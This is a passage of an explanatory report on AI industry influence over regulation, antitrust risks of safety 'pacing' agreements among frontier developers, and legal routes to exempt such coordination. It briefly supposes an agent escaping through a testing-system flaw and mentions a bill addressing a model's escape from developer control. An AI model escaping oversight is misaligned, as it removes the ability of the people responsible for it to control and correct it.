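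Wei and colleagues, from Harvard and the RAND Corporation, a research institute, held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 to ask experts which outcomes they feared. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Most interviewees came from American universities and think tanks. Two were current or former congressional staff, and four worked in Britain or the European Union. None worked at a company that develops general-purpose AI models. The interviewer showed them a list of ways in which industry can influence policy, invited them to add others, and asked which mattered most for AI.

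| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose an "AI arms race" with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with policymakers |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Funding university laboratories |
| Managing information | 9 | Withholding details of how a company trained its model |
| Status | 7 | Officials' deference to famous executives |
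| Influence on the media | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | A venture capital firm's promise to fund friendly candidates |

Most interviewees worried about weak rules or no rules. Only three talked about companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two doubted it was happening. One said AI developers weren't trying to protect their products because the products weren't yet a commercial success, a reason that no longer holds. The other said barriers created by regulation hardly matter when a single training run costs billions of dollars. Most interviewees also thought American AI policy was not captured at the time, although many disliked how much influence the industry had.

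The counts show which channels these experts considered important, but not how far any of them changed a law. The researchers did not choose their interviewees at random, and the list may have prompted some of the answers. No current employee of a developer took part, so the study lacks the companies' side. It may still be right about the direction of the pressure. The researchers observed that some companies support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private, which is a good reason to check what they ask for in meetings.

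In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) sorted industry influence into 27 mechanisms in five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market influence, evading the law, and shaping what people know and say about AI. They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. A group of researchers had collected 25 of the articles because they seemed relevant. The other 75 were Reuters articles from the months around three international AI summits, drawn from a search that returned 24,629 results.

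The researchers recorded 249 instances of capture mechanisms and found at least one in 64 of the 75 Reuters articles. The most common groups of mechanisms were evasion of the law and attempts to shape public discussion. About half of all 100 articles contained an argument justifying the industry's position. The most common argument, found in 16 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation.

These numbers depend heavily on how the researchers chose and labelled the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from their own collection but only 3% of the Reuters sample. Two people labelled each article separately. Before discussing their differences, they had picked exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. The list of mechanisms also includes exaggerating what AI can do and breaking privacy law, which count as capture only if policy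 changes as a result.

Birhane and colleagues say that their work is descriptive and doesn't measure how these mechanisms affect regulation, so their conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency goes beyond their data. Their list of mechanisms is more useful as a guide to what investigators should look for.

### Lobbyists, elections and jobs

Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, a record for each, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). These figures add up to $5.79 million, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, puts the combined total at about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting methods in the filings.

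Anthropic's lobbying spending has grown about fortyfold in three years. It first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). But the newer companies are only now catching up with older ones. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026) reports that Microsoft has spent at least $2 million in every quarter since 2021 and that Google regularly spends more than $3 million.

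OpenAI's lobbyists discussed cybersecurity tests for frontier models, safety oversight, copyright, and antitrust protection for companies that share information. Anthropic's topics included export controls, children's online safety, and data centres' electricity costs. As Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes, the topics in a filing and the money spent don't show which side a company took or whether it succeeded.

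Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, said all the money was on the side of no regulation, according to Infobae. That is probably too strong, since Anthropic's chief executive has publicly asked for mandatory testing. Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says the industry's lobbying aims as much to discourage regulation as to win government support (PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026)).

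The companies have also suffered large defeats. They tried and failed to get Congress to ban state AI regulation, according to Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026). The government used export controls to stop the spread of Anthropic's Fable model. A fully captured government probably wouldn't have done that to a leading developer, though it might have if its favoured companies wanted to hold that developer back.

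Election spending is much larger than lobbying. By December 2025 Leading the Future had raised more than $100 million, about 17 times what the three companies reported for their record quarter of lobbying. Its donors included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI. Lau and colleagues report that an affiliated group planned a $10 million advertising campaign for a federal law that would override state laws, and that one of Meta's political groups promised "tens of millions" for state candidates. A campaign against one bill's sponsor can discourage other legislators, even those no lobbyist has visited. This effect would be very hard to prove because no one can count the bills that legislators decided not to write.

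People also move between the companies and government. Birhane and colleagues found ten prominent cases: six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of them, the official still held a stake in a company while in office. The French case is Cédric O, a former digital minister who took a stake in the AI company Mistral. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that he then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral. In Washington, a senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, left for a policy job at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first AI forum Schumer organised.

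Ten cases from news reports don't show how often people move between AI developers and government. A move also isn't evidence of a bad decision, since governments need people who understand the technology, and many such people have worked for developers.

### Does regulation protect the biggest developers?

The usual argument that AI regulation helps incumbents is based on fixed costs. Suppose every developer, whatever its size, has to spend $10 million a year on tests, paperwork and lawyers. This is 0.02% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 50% for one that earns $20 million, so the rule might ruin the small company while hardly affecting the large one.

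Regulation has favored large companies over small ones in other industries, sometimes through rules with good aims. Peltzman points to drug approval and the American banking reforms of 2010, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Large drug companies cope much better than small innovators with the cost of proving that a drug works, and the banking rules led many smaller banks to leave the business.

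Lawmakers can spare small companies with a threshold, such as California's $500 million in annual revenue. The figures below assume the same invented cost of $10 million.

| Annual revenue | Cost if the rule covers everyone | Cost with a $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 50% of revenue | None |
| Just under $500 million | About 2% | None |
| Just over $500 million | About 2% | About 2% |
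| $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

A threshold removes most of the problem for start-ups. A company just above it still spends 2% of its revenue on compliance, a hundred times the share that the $50 billion company spends, but that is unlikely to drive it out of business. A company just below the threshold may have a reason to grow more slowly. If it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, growing from $490 million to $510 million in revenue earns it $4 million but adds $10 million in compliance costs.

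Stigler's theory gives some reason to expect exemptions of this kind. He found that small companies have more influence in politics than in the market. For example, the smallest oil refineries received import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, while the largest received 3.8%.

A revenue threshold would not solve the problems of regulating open-weight developers, who publish a model's parameters so that anyone can run or modify it. They may earn very little from a powerful model, in which case the threshold would exempt them however dangerous the model was. If the law did cover them, it might require them to withdraw a model that thousands of people had already copied, which would be impossible however much they spent.

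Legislators may also lower the threshold later. At $50 million, the same $10 million would take 20% of a newly covered company's revenue.

The content of the rules can also favor some companies over others. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that only their competitors have to spend more. Some interviewees worried that voluntary safety policies such as Anthropic's set the agenda for later laws. A competitor that had found a different and perhaps better way to make its models safe might have to rebuild its procedures to match. It would then spend more than the $10 million in the example, while the company whose methods the law had copied would spend less.

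A licence could be a stronger barrier than any of these costs, because an agency that must approve each model can keep a newcomer out altogether, as the Civil Aeronautics Board did with airlines. Amodei's plan would let the government block a model on only four safety grounds, which would make such exclusion harder. But a delay of several months would still hurt a new company with one product and a year's cash much more than it would hurt Google.

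So far, though, the evidence from AI mostly concerns pressure for weak rules or none. The interviewees feared that outcome, Leading the Future campaigned for it, and companies wanted it when they asked Congress to override the states. The case that AI rules protect incumbents rests mainly on theory and on evidence from other industries, and the main American laws spare small companies. The case will deserve more weight if Congress creates a licence. For both kinds of capture, the evidence that companies have tried to influence policy is much stronger than the evidence that they have moved it away from the public interest.

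### What could governments do about it?

One remedy is to give officials enough money and expertise to check what companies tell them. Wei and colleagues recommend more funding for technical staff, public computing resources, and research that doesn't depend on industry. The American testing centre is too small to do much of this checking. Governments could pay specialists above the normal civil service scale, but would struggle to match what a frontier developer can offer. Expertise may make officials more cautious about regulating. One interviewee thought that congressional offices with technical staff were less likely to support the most extreme rules, which could reflect industry influence or better judgement.

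A cooling-off period bars officials from working for companies they regulated for some time after they leave government. In Laffont and Tirole's terms, the delay makes a promised job worth less. But it may also discourage good people from joining the government. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that AI policy has few credible leaders who are independent of the industry and would not look for a job there after working in government. Private evaluators who depend on developers for work can face a similar conflict of interest, which a rule that covers only officials would not address.

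Disclosure of meetings, gifts and donations would help journalists and opponents see who is trying to influence a decision. Most of the experts who spoke to Wei and colleagues doubted it would be enough. It would probably work better if companies had to disclose the changes they requested in a bill as well as the bill's name. An investigator could then compare those requests with the final text, which would provide something close to the evidence Carpenter and Moss ask for. But companies could still make their most important requests in conversation, and disclosure would do nothing about officials who sincerely agree with the companies.

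Governments can also fund public-interest groups and give them rights such as seeing drafts and evidence, having time to respond before a decision, and challenging it in court. This would address the imbalance that Stigler described, since one funded group could act for millions of households that each have little reason to act for themselves. A chapter by Daniel Schwarcz in Carpenter and Moss's book covers consumer programmes of this sort in insurance regulation. These groups would need to take part early, because the first draft of a law settles much of what follows.

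Someone would have to choose the groups, and both officials and companies would prefer friendly ones. The groups may also have donors and aims of their own. More consultation takes time, which is a serious drawback if dangerous models are only months away. A right to see the evidence would achieve little under the current American scheme, because the government keeps its tests of frontier models classified.

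## When is a safety agreement a cartel?

Companies can agree among themselves to limit competition, even without a friendly regulator. American law has prohibited many such agreements since 1890. Frontier developers that promise one another to slow down may be breaking that law, even if they are right about the danger.

### What the Sherman Act prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, this would cover almost any business contract, since a shop that promises to buy all its flour from one mill can no longer buy from another. The Supreme Court therefore reads the Act as prohibiting only unreasonable restraints. Section 1 also requires an agreement, so a developer that decides alone to delay a model doesn't violate it.

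Courts have two main ways of deciding whether a restraint is unreasonable, as the American law firm Holland & Knight explains in its analysis of pacing agreements. One is to condemn an agreement outright, or "per se", because agreements of its kind almost always harm customers. Courts treat fixing prices, rigging bids, dividing up customers and agreeing to produce less this way. If three paving companies take turns submitting the lowest bid for a town's roads, the court won't consider evidence that their prices were fair.

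Courts weigh most other agreements under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff first has to show that the agreement substantially harms competition in some market. The defendants can then point to a benefit for competition, such as a better product. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a milder restriction would have achieved the same benefit. Courts would probably apply this test to two hospitals that buy a scanner together and agree on its opening hours. Such cases are slow and expensive, and defendants win most of them.

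The choice between the two methods could therefore decide a case about pacing. Holland & Knight thinks hardly any safety justification would save an agreement that a court classed as a bare promise to limit output. Private plaintiffs who win recover three times their loss, and the Justice Department can prosecute clear violations as crimes.

### The engineers who argued that competition was dangerous

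In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers had an ethics rule against competing on price. A client had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. When the Justice Department sued, the society argued that engineers who had to undercut one another would spend less time on their designs, and that badly designed structures would endanger the public.

The Supreme Court rejected this defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) without deciding whether cheap engineering was dangerous. The Court reasoned that Congress had already chosen competition, so under the rule of reason a judge may consider only whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition. Defendants can't win by arguing that competition itself is harmful. An industry that believes competition is harmful in its own market has to ask Congress for an exemption.

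Developers who argue publicly for pacing say that competition pushes them to build powerful models faster than they can make them safe. The engineers made a very similar argument in the 1978 case, that competition would push them to design bridges too cheaply, and lost. A judge who follows that decision could fully believe the developers and still rule against them.

Good motives aren't much of a defense either. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), about a hundred lawyers who defended poor people in Washington refused to take new cases until the city raised their fees. Higher fees might well have led to better representation, but the Supreme Court still condemned the boycott outright as price fixing.

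The engineers' rule kept clients from comparing prices but didn't require any safety checks, whereas developers could write a pacing agreement that required particular safety work. The Court also left room for professional rules that help a market function, for example by preventing deception. A shared rule against misreporting test results might qualify.

### Can preventing a disaster promote competition?

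David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, is more optimistic about pacing. According to Clubic, he argued on LinkedIn that agreements that prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition, and that the doctrine of ancillary restraints protects them.

An ancillary restraint is a limit on competition that is a subordinate part of a legitimate collaboration and reasonably necessary to it. For example, a dentist who sells her practice may promise the buyer not to open another one across the street for two years. On its own, this would be an agreement between two dentists not to compete, but it is lawful as part of the sale because nobody would pay much for a practice if the patients might follow the seller to a new one. A promise not to practise anywhere in the country for thirty years would go well beyond what is reasonably necessary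 for the sale.

A slowdown can increase expected output, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an agreement cuts the industry's output by 5% for one year but removes a 2% chance of a disaster that would halve output for the following ten years. In the disaster, the industry would lose five years' worth of output, so removing a 2% chance of it saves a tenth of a year's output on average. The agreement reduces output by only a twentieth of a year's worth, so expected output rises.

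This argument is better than the engineers' because it doesn't treat competition as the problem, but it depends heavily on the probability of an AI disaster. At 1% the gain and the loss are equal, and below that the agreement reduces output. Nobody has measured that probability to within a percentage point, and a judge might be unwilling to base a verdict on the defendants' estimate.

Lawrence's argument also requires the delay to be part of a real joint project. If two developers build a safety test together and agree not to release the models under test until the results are in, the delay serves the test. Clubic's account of the doctrine suggests that the defence is much weaker if the pause is the core of the agreement. John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, told Clubic that the companies had put themselves in a difficult position by talking about slowing down.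 He thinks they could have emphasised joint safety protocols and treated later releases as a consequence.

Holland & Knight similarly distinguish a promise to slow down collectively from a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. Under the second promise, a company that finishes its safety work early can release its model early, so it still has a reason to compete.

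### Why restraint and collusion can look identical

A standard economic model shows why outsiders struggle to tell an honest safety agreement from a cartel. In it, two companies sell the same AI service. The price in dollars is 120 minus the total number of units they sell, and production costs nothing.

Suppose first that they compete, and that each expects the other to sell 40 units. A company that also sells 40 brings the total to 80 and the price to $40, so it earns $1,600. If it sold 41 units, the price would fall to $39, and if it sold 39, the price would rise to $41. Either way it would earn $1,599. Neither company can earn more by selling a different amount as long as the other sells 40.

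If they collude, they choose the total output that earns them the most together, which is 60 units at $60. That brings in $3,600, or $1,800 each. The buyers' surplus in the table is the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they do pay.

| | Competing | Colluding |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold by each company | 40 | 30 |
| Total units | 80 | 60 |
| Price | $40 | $60 |
| Profit of each company | $1,600 | $1,800 |
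| Buyers' surplus | $3,200 | $1,800 |
| Surplus of buyers and sellers together | $6,400 | $5,400 |

Collusion costs the buyers $1,400 but earns the companies only $400. The other $1,000 is the lost value of the 20 units the companies no longer make.

So far the example leaves out harm to people outside the market. The missing 20 units were worth $1,000, or $50 each on average, so the cut helps society only if they would have done more than $50 of harm each, on average, to outsiders. If the average is $70, the cut prevents $1,400 of harm at a cost of $1,000, and society is $400 better off. If the average is $20, it prevents $400 of harm and society is $600 worse off. Output, price and profits are the same in both cases, so an investigator couldn't tell which case it was even with complete access to the companies' accounts.

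Profit from an agreement doesn't prove bad faith, because in the example each company earns the extra $200 whether the danger is real or invented. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that pacing would let loss-making developers cut their spending on training without fear that more aggressive competitors would overtake them. That is quite possibly true, and a good reason to look closely at what the developers propose.

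Sincerity doesn't prove that an agreement is good, either. The colluding companies choose 60 units because that total is the most profitable, regardless of the harm to outsiders. If every unit did $20 of harm, the best total for society would be 100 units, where the price equals the harm, and that is more than the companies sell even when they compete. If every unit did $90 of harm, the best total would be 30, half of what the cartel sells. Companies that were really trying to prevent harm would loosen the limit when safety tests went well, and would sometimes tighten it below the most profitable level. Outsiders can watch for this if they have an independent estimate of the harm.

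Each company is also tempted to break the agreement. If one goes back to 40 units while the other stays at 30, the price is $50, so the first company earns $2,000 and the other $1,500. Developers in a race face the same pattern of incentives, so a safety agreement, like a cartel, needs a way to catch members who cheat if it is to survive. The American Conservative compares embedded evaluators to the published rates that railroads lobbied for, which stopped members of a railroad cartel from secretly undercutting one another. Developers could reduce the risk of evaluators helping to enforce a cartel by letting them report safety failures without passing one company's training schedule or release plans to another.

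Competition can also weaken without any agreement. *The "Safety" Cartel*, a newsletter article by aicentral that criticizes the developers, points out that Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI and that Amazon has a large stake in Anthropic. If each company in the example owned a quarter of the other, taking business from its rival would reduce the value of its own stake, so each would sell about 37 units instead of 40. Section 1 wouldn't apply to their output decisions, because each company would have decided independently.

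The example simplifies a great deal. Pacing limits how fast models improve more than it limits how many units a company sells, so customers might get a worse product at the same price. A limit on improvement may also prevent much more harm, or much less, than a limit on sales would.

### Which agreements carry the most risk?

European carmakers showed how cooperation on a cleaner technology can turn into a cartel. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group worked together on systems that clean diesel exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue. They also agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and on how far a car could travel between refills. In effect, each assured the others that it would not clean its exhaust better than the law required, although the technology allowed it. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million, about $1 billion. Daimler paid no fine because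 it had revealed the cartel.

The Commission objected to the carmakers' agreement because it removed competition to do better than a legal minimum. It didn't accuse them of fixing prices, and it had no objection to some of their other joint work, such as a standard filler neck for the AdBlue tank.

Unlike the carmakers, who agreed to provide less, developers who want to pace AI are aiming for more safety, but a shared safety standard can easily become an upper limit. If four developers agree to test every model for four weeks, none has to worry that a competitor will test for eight and advertise it. Roger Alford, the former antitrust official, warns in Clubic that developers who agreed not to deploy safety measures could face accusations of quality-fixing, which means agreeing not to improve a product. A standard that sets a minimum and lets each company exceed it is much safer legally, and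 probably in practice too.

No court has yet ruled on a safety agreement between AI developers. The table ranks five possible agreements from least to most exposed to antitrust liability, based on how much freedom each leaves the companies to make their own decisions.

| Agreement | What each company still decides alone | Main antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident reports | What to build, how to fix faults and when to release | Reports may reveal a competitor's plans |
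| Common tests | What to do about the results | Incumbents may design tests that suit their own models |
| Capability checkpoints | How fast to develop, until a model reaches the checkpoint | Delays releases, and may shut out newcomers |
| Limits on computing power | How to use the permitted amount | Limits a main ingredient of every new model |
| Agreed release dates | What to put in the model | Directly removes competition to be first |

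Sharing incident reports carries the least cartel risk because companies learn about a danger without being limited in what they may do next. If a company reports that an agent escaped through a particular flaw in a testing system, competitors can fix the same flaw. If the company also disclosed when its next model would be ready, the report would be harder to defend.

Common tests help customers compare models, which improves competition, but large AI developers could use the tests to exclude rivals if they dominated the body that designs them. Makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring in buildings, did something similar in 1980. They recruited 230 people to join a private fire safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit, and their side won by 394 votes to 390. A plastic conduit maker sued one of the steel companies, and in *Allied Tube & Conduit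 Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court held that the company had no immunity from antitrust law.

A capability checkpoint attaches a consequence to a test result. Holland & Knight give the example of a model that can exploit software vulnerabilities by itself at a certain success rate. Its developer would then have to certify it as safe in specified ways before developing or deploying it further. The restriction is tied to a specific danger, and a company that solves the problem quickly can proceed quickly, which gives some support to the ancillary restraint argument. But as aicentral observes, a company that helps to set the threshold also influences when a competitor's model can clear it.

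Limits on computing power restrict every large model, including those that turn out to be harmless. Developers could defend them as easier to verify than a checkpoint, but a judge would see them as much like a quota on raw materials. Agreed release dates are the hardest to defend, because once two companies have finished their safety tests, promising to release their models on the same day adds no safety.

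Details could change this order. For example, a limit on computing power that lasted only until an independent test was ready might be easier to defend than a permanent checkpoint that only two companies could pass.

### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is a consortium that Anthropic set up to scan critical infrastructure for security flaws with its Mythos model. Members share sensitive technical information and best practices, and get access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic has described as far more capable than any publicly available system. According to aicentral, an April 2026 ProMarket analysis argued that the arrangement could violate Section 1 and that AI companies have a record of exaggerating security risks to justify restricting access to their models.

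Members that compete with one another might share information that makes them less eager to compete. Companies left outside might also lose business because they can't use the best tool for finding flaws in their own products. For instance, a security company without Mythos Preview could struggle to win customers from one that has it.

Anthropic has a reasonable explanation for limiting access. A model that finds flaws for defenders will also find them for attackers, so it makes sense to give defenders access first. American law also generally allows a company to choose its own customers. The criticism would be much stronger if members helped decide whether their own competitors could join, because the restriction would then come from an agreement among competitors. It would also be stronger if Anthropic kept access limited after the danger had passed. Anthropic's benefit from exclusivity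 doesn't establish whether the criticism is right, as the two companies in the example show.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay on pacing, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in a federal court in California. The case is *Buist v. Anthropic, PBC* (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They allege that the four companies violated Section 1 by agreeing to slow the improvement of their models, and they ask for triple damages and an order ending the agreement.

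The plaintiffs in this case say the companies agreed in public, whereas most cartel cases depend on secret meetings. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that they cite no internal documents or confidential witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer, and the same-day endorsements by Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as acceptance.

The companies can reply that agreeing with an essay isn't the same as agreeing to a deal. Musk's "Dario is right" doesn't commit his company to anything. Altman did commit OpenAI to embedded evaluators, but they don't by themselves slow anyone down, and a company can adopt them without talking to its competitors. The plaintiffs have better evidence from Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, who confirmed on 15 September that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several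 weeks. The antitrust risk is modest if they were designing common tests, but much greater if they were discussing limits on training.

Amodei also wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, and Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin work (both quoted in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026)). The plaintiffs believe this shows that the companies understood the legal risk and went ahead. Amodei's request fits an innocent explanation equally well, since Anthropic may have been waiting for permission. Altman's reply is harder to explain that way, but he was talking about giving the public confidence in AI safety, which could mean work that needs no exemption.

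The plaintiffs claim a "quality-adjusted overcharge", meaning that they pay the same price for a product that has improved less than it would have under competition. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month for a service worth $22 to her, and competition would have produced one worth $25 at the same price. She has lost roughly $3 a month. To prove such a loss, the plaintiffs would have to estimate the quality of a model that nobody built. They concede that any slowdown has not yet affected the models on sale, which makes their claim for damages weaker than their request for a court order.

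Stan reports that the plaintiffs don't allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety. He also has a financial interest, since lawyers in a successful class action usually receive part of the money. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that all of them may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption (So, *Chatbot subscribers accuse AI giants of antitrust law breach*, 2026).

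SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and send its part of the dispute to private arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in late October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). On 16 November, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that the judge had refused to let it separate. That ruling doesn't decide whether any of the four companies broke the law. The court had scheduled a first case conference for 23 December.

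A court order against the alleged agreement would still let each company slow down on its own. But according to the plaintiffs, executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed a statement in July acknowledging "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

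## Can government involvement make industry coordination lawful and safe?

Developers that want to slow down together could ask the government to protect them from antitrust law. Protection from a single agency may not help much, because the Justice Department, the FTC, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring antitrust cases. A letter from the Justice Department would not have stopped the chatbot subscribers from suing in September. The table compares six legal routes.

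| Route | Who could still sue | Would it cover a joint limit on pace? |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Private plaintiffs, states, and the Justice Department if it changes its mind | Only if the department approves the plan |
| Agency guidance | Private plaintiffs and states | Not on the 2014 model |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Anyone, but under gentler rules | Probably not |
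| Section 708 of the Defense Production Act | Anyone, but companies that followed the procedure have a defence | Perhaps, if it serves national defence |
| New statutory exemption | Depends on the text | If Congress says so |
| Mandatory rule | Nobody with much hope of winning, if companies merely obey it | Yes |

### Letters and guidance

A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would challenge it. The department replies with a business review letter, in which it may say that it doesn't intend to sue, say that it will, or decline to answer, according to Felstead's (2025) survey of the legal options, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. Even a favourable answer states only the department's present intention. A developer that gets no clear answer has revealed its plan to the authorities and received nothing in return,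 which Felstead thinks may be one reason developers had not asked.

A letter is most useful when the plan is specific. In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful competitor that comes close to building human-level AI first. OpenAI may lawfully stop competing on its own. But it would have to agree with the competitor on the terms of its assistance, and Felstead thinks the result could count as an agreement to restrict output. OpenAI could show the department a draft of the agreement before signing it.

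Guidance covers a whole class of conduct instead of one plan. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They meant technical material, such as malware signatures, not prices, output or business strategy. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles, the statement is a good model for sharing information about weaknesses in AI models but doesn't settle whether companies may agree on release dates or the pace of development. Judges may find guidance persuasive in a private lawsuit, but they don't have to follow it.

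The two agencies also had broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors, issued in 2000, but they withdrew them in December 2024 and have since opened a joint inquiry into replacing them. They were still working on the new version in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). There is no sign that they had finished by mid-November, when antitrust experts were still telling the Chamber that guidance on AI safety would be welcome. Reviving the old guidelines wouldn't help much. They offered a "safety zone" to companies with a combined market share of 20% or less, or to research projects with at least three independent rivals, and Felstead doubts that the leading AI developers would qualify.

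### Statutes that already exist

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research, testing and production. A judge must assess a qualifying venture under the rule of reason and may not condemn it outright. If the companies have notified the government, a successful plaintiff recovers only its actual loss instead of three times that amount.

Felstead expects the Act to cover developers that jointly design attacks to find weaknesses in their own models, or that exchange technical benchmarks. The Act probably doesn't cover a pause, because its definition of a joint venture leaves out agreements that restrict the supply of a product. Its main protection is for people making or performing a contract, so looser cooperation may fall outside it.

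Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. The president can approve voluntary agreements among companies to help provide for national defence, and the companies then have a defence against antitrust claims over actions they take to carry them out. A federal official chairs the meetings and keeps a full transcript, and the attorney general must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. The agreement lapses after five years unless officials renew it. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 for an agreement on medical supplies during the pandemic.

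An agreement to prevent AI cyberattacks on power stations might well qualify as national defence, but one to slow all AI progress would be less likely to. The president would also have to want any such agreement, which seems unlikely under Trump. Felstead mentions section 708 only as a subject for further work, but it deserves more attention because it already contains many of the safeguards a new law would need.

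### A new exemption, and Felstead's proposal

In 2015 Congress went further than the 2014 guidance and exempted companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats for security purposes. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for information and assistance relating to "frontier model risk". The institute also proposes letting the Justice Department and the FTC obtain a court order against anticompetitive conduct that the exemption would otherwise protect. Felstead supports the draft, partly because warnings about a dangerous model may need to be shared quickly.

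He also proposes amending the research Act to permit some pauses. Companies would have to show that a pause was linked to reducing a particular risk, and agree on it through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. Besides the two changes in law, he wants new guidelines that include AI safety work, and he wants the Justice Department to invite developers to request letters.

The pause Felstead is considering comes from a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and on similar models. Other developers are notified and stop work on similar models too. Researchers investigate the danger, and work resumes once the developers have met set safety thresholds. In one version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, so that competitors never negotiate with one another.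 Felstead thinks a judge might view this version more favorably, especially if the tests left the auditor no discretion. But one company's failure would still stop another company's work, so the judge might well treat the arrangement as an agreement between competitors.

The most serious gap in the research amendment is that Felstead asks for a reviewable process but doesn't settle who would review it. If the developers choose the danger, the threshold and the length of the pause, they could satisfy most of his conditions and still choose the most profitable pause. He presents his ideas as starting points. In a later article, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) adds that any mechanism needs conditions to stop companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion.

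### A mandatory rule

A company that pauses because the law requires it has not agreed to anything with its competitors. In *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), landlords argued that a city's rent ceilings amounted to price fixing. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the city had imposed the ceilings and the landlords were only obeying them. The same reasoning would apply to a statutory limit on AI development, which would also bind developers that refuse to accept one voluntarily.

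In September, Amodei already thought that regulating all American frontier developers would be the most effective form of pacing, according to a passage quoted in The American Conservative. By November he was concentrating on legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for a law, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, Anthropic's draft bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model if there was a foreseeable risk that it would soon do over $1 billion of damage or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. This would stop individual models but would not limit how fast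 the industry moves, so developers that wanted a common limit would still need an agreement or another rule.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the government could already require American companies to pace development, at short notice and without Congress. A developer could challenge such an order in court, whatever power officials relied on. A statute would give the order a firmer legal basis. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it isn't yet clear what the new majority will do about AI.

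### What companies and officials said in autumn 2026

Amodei suggested in a footnote to his September essay that companies could coordinate "with government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions" (Holland & Knight). Three days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind didn't need an exemption to work together on safety, and compared their work to cooperation between airlines (김, *오픈AI "앤스로픽·구글 딥마인드와 AI 안전 협력 중"*, a Korean article based on a Bloomberg report).

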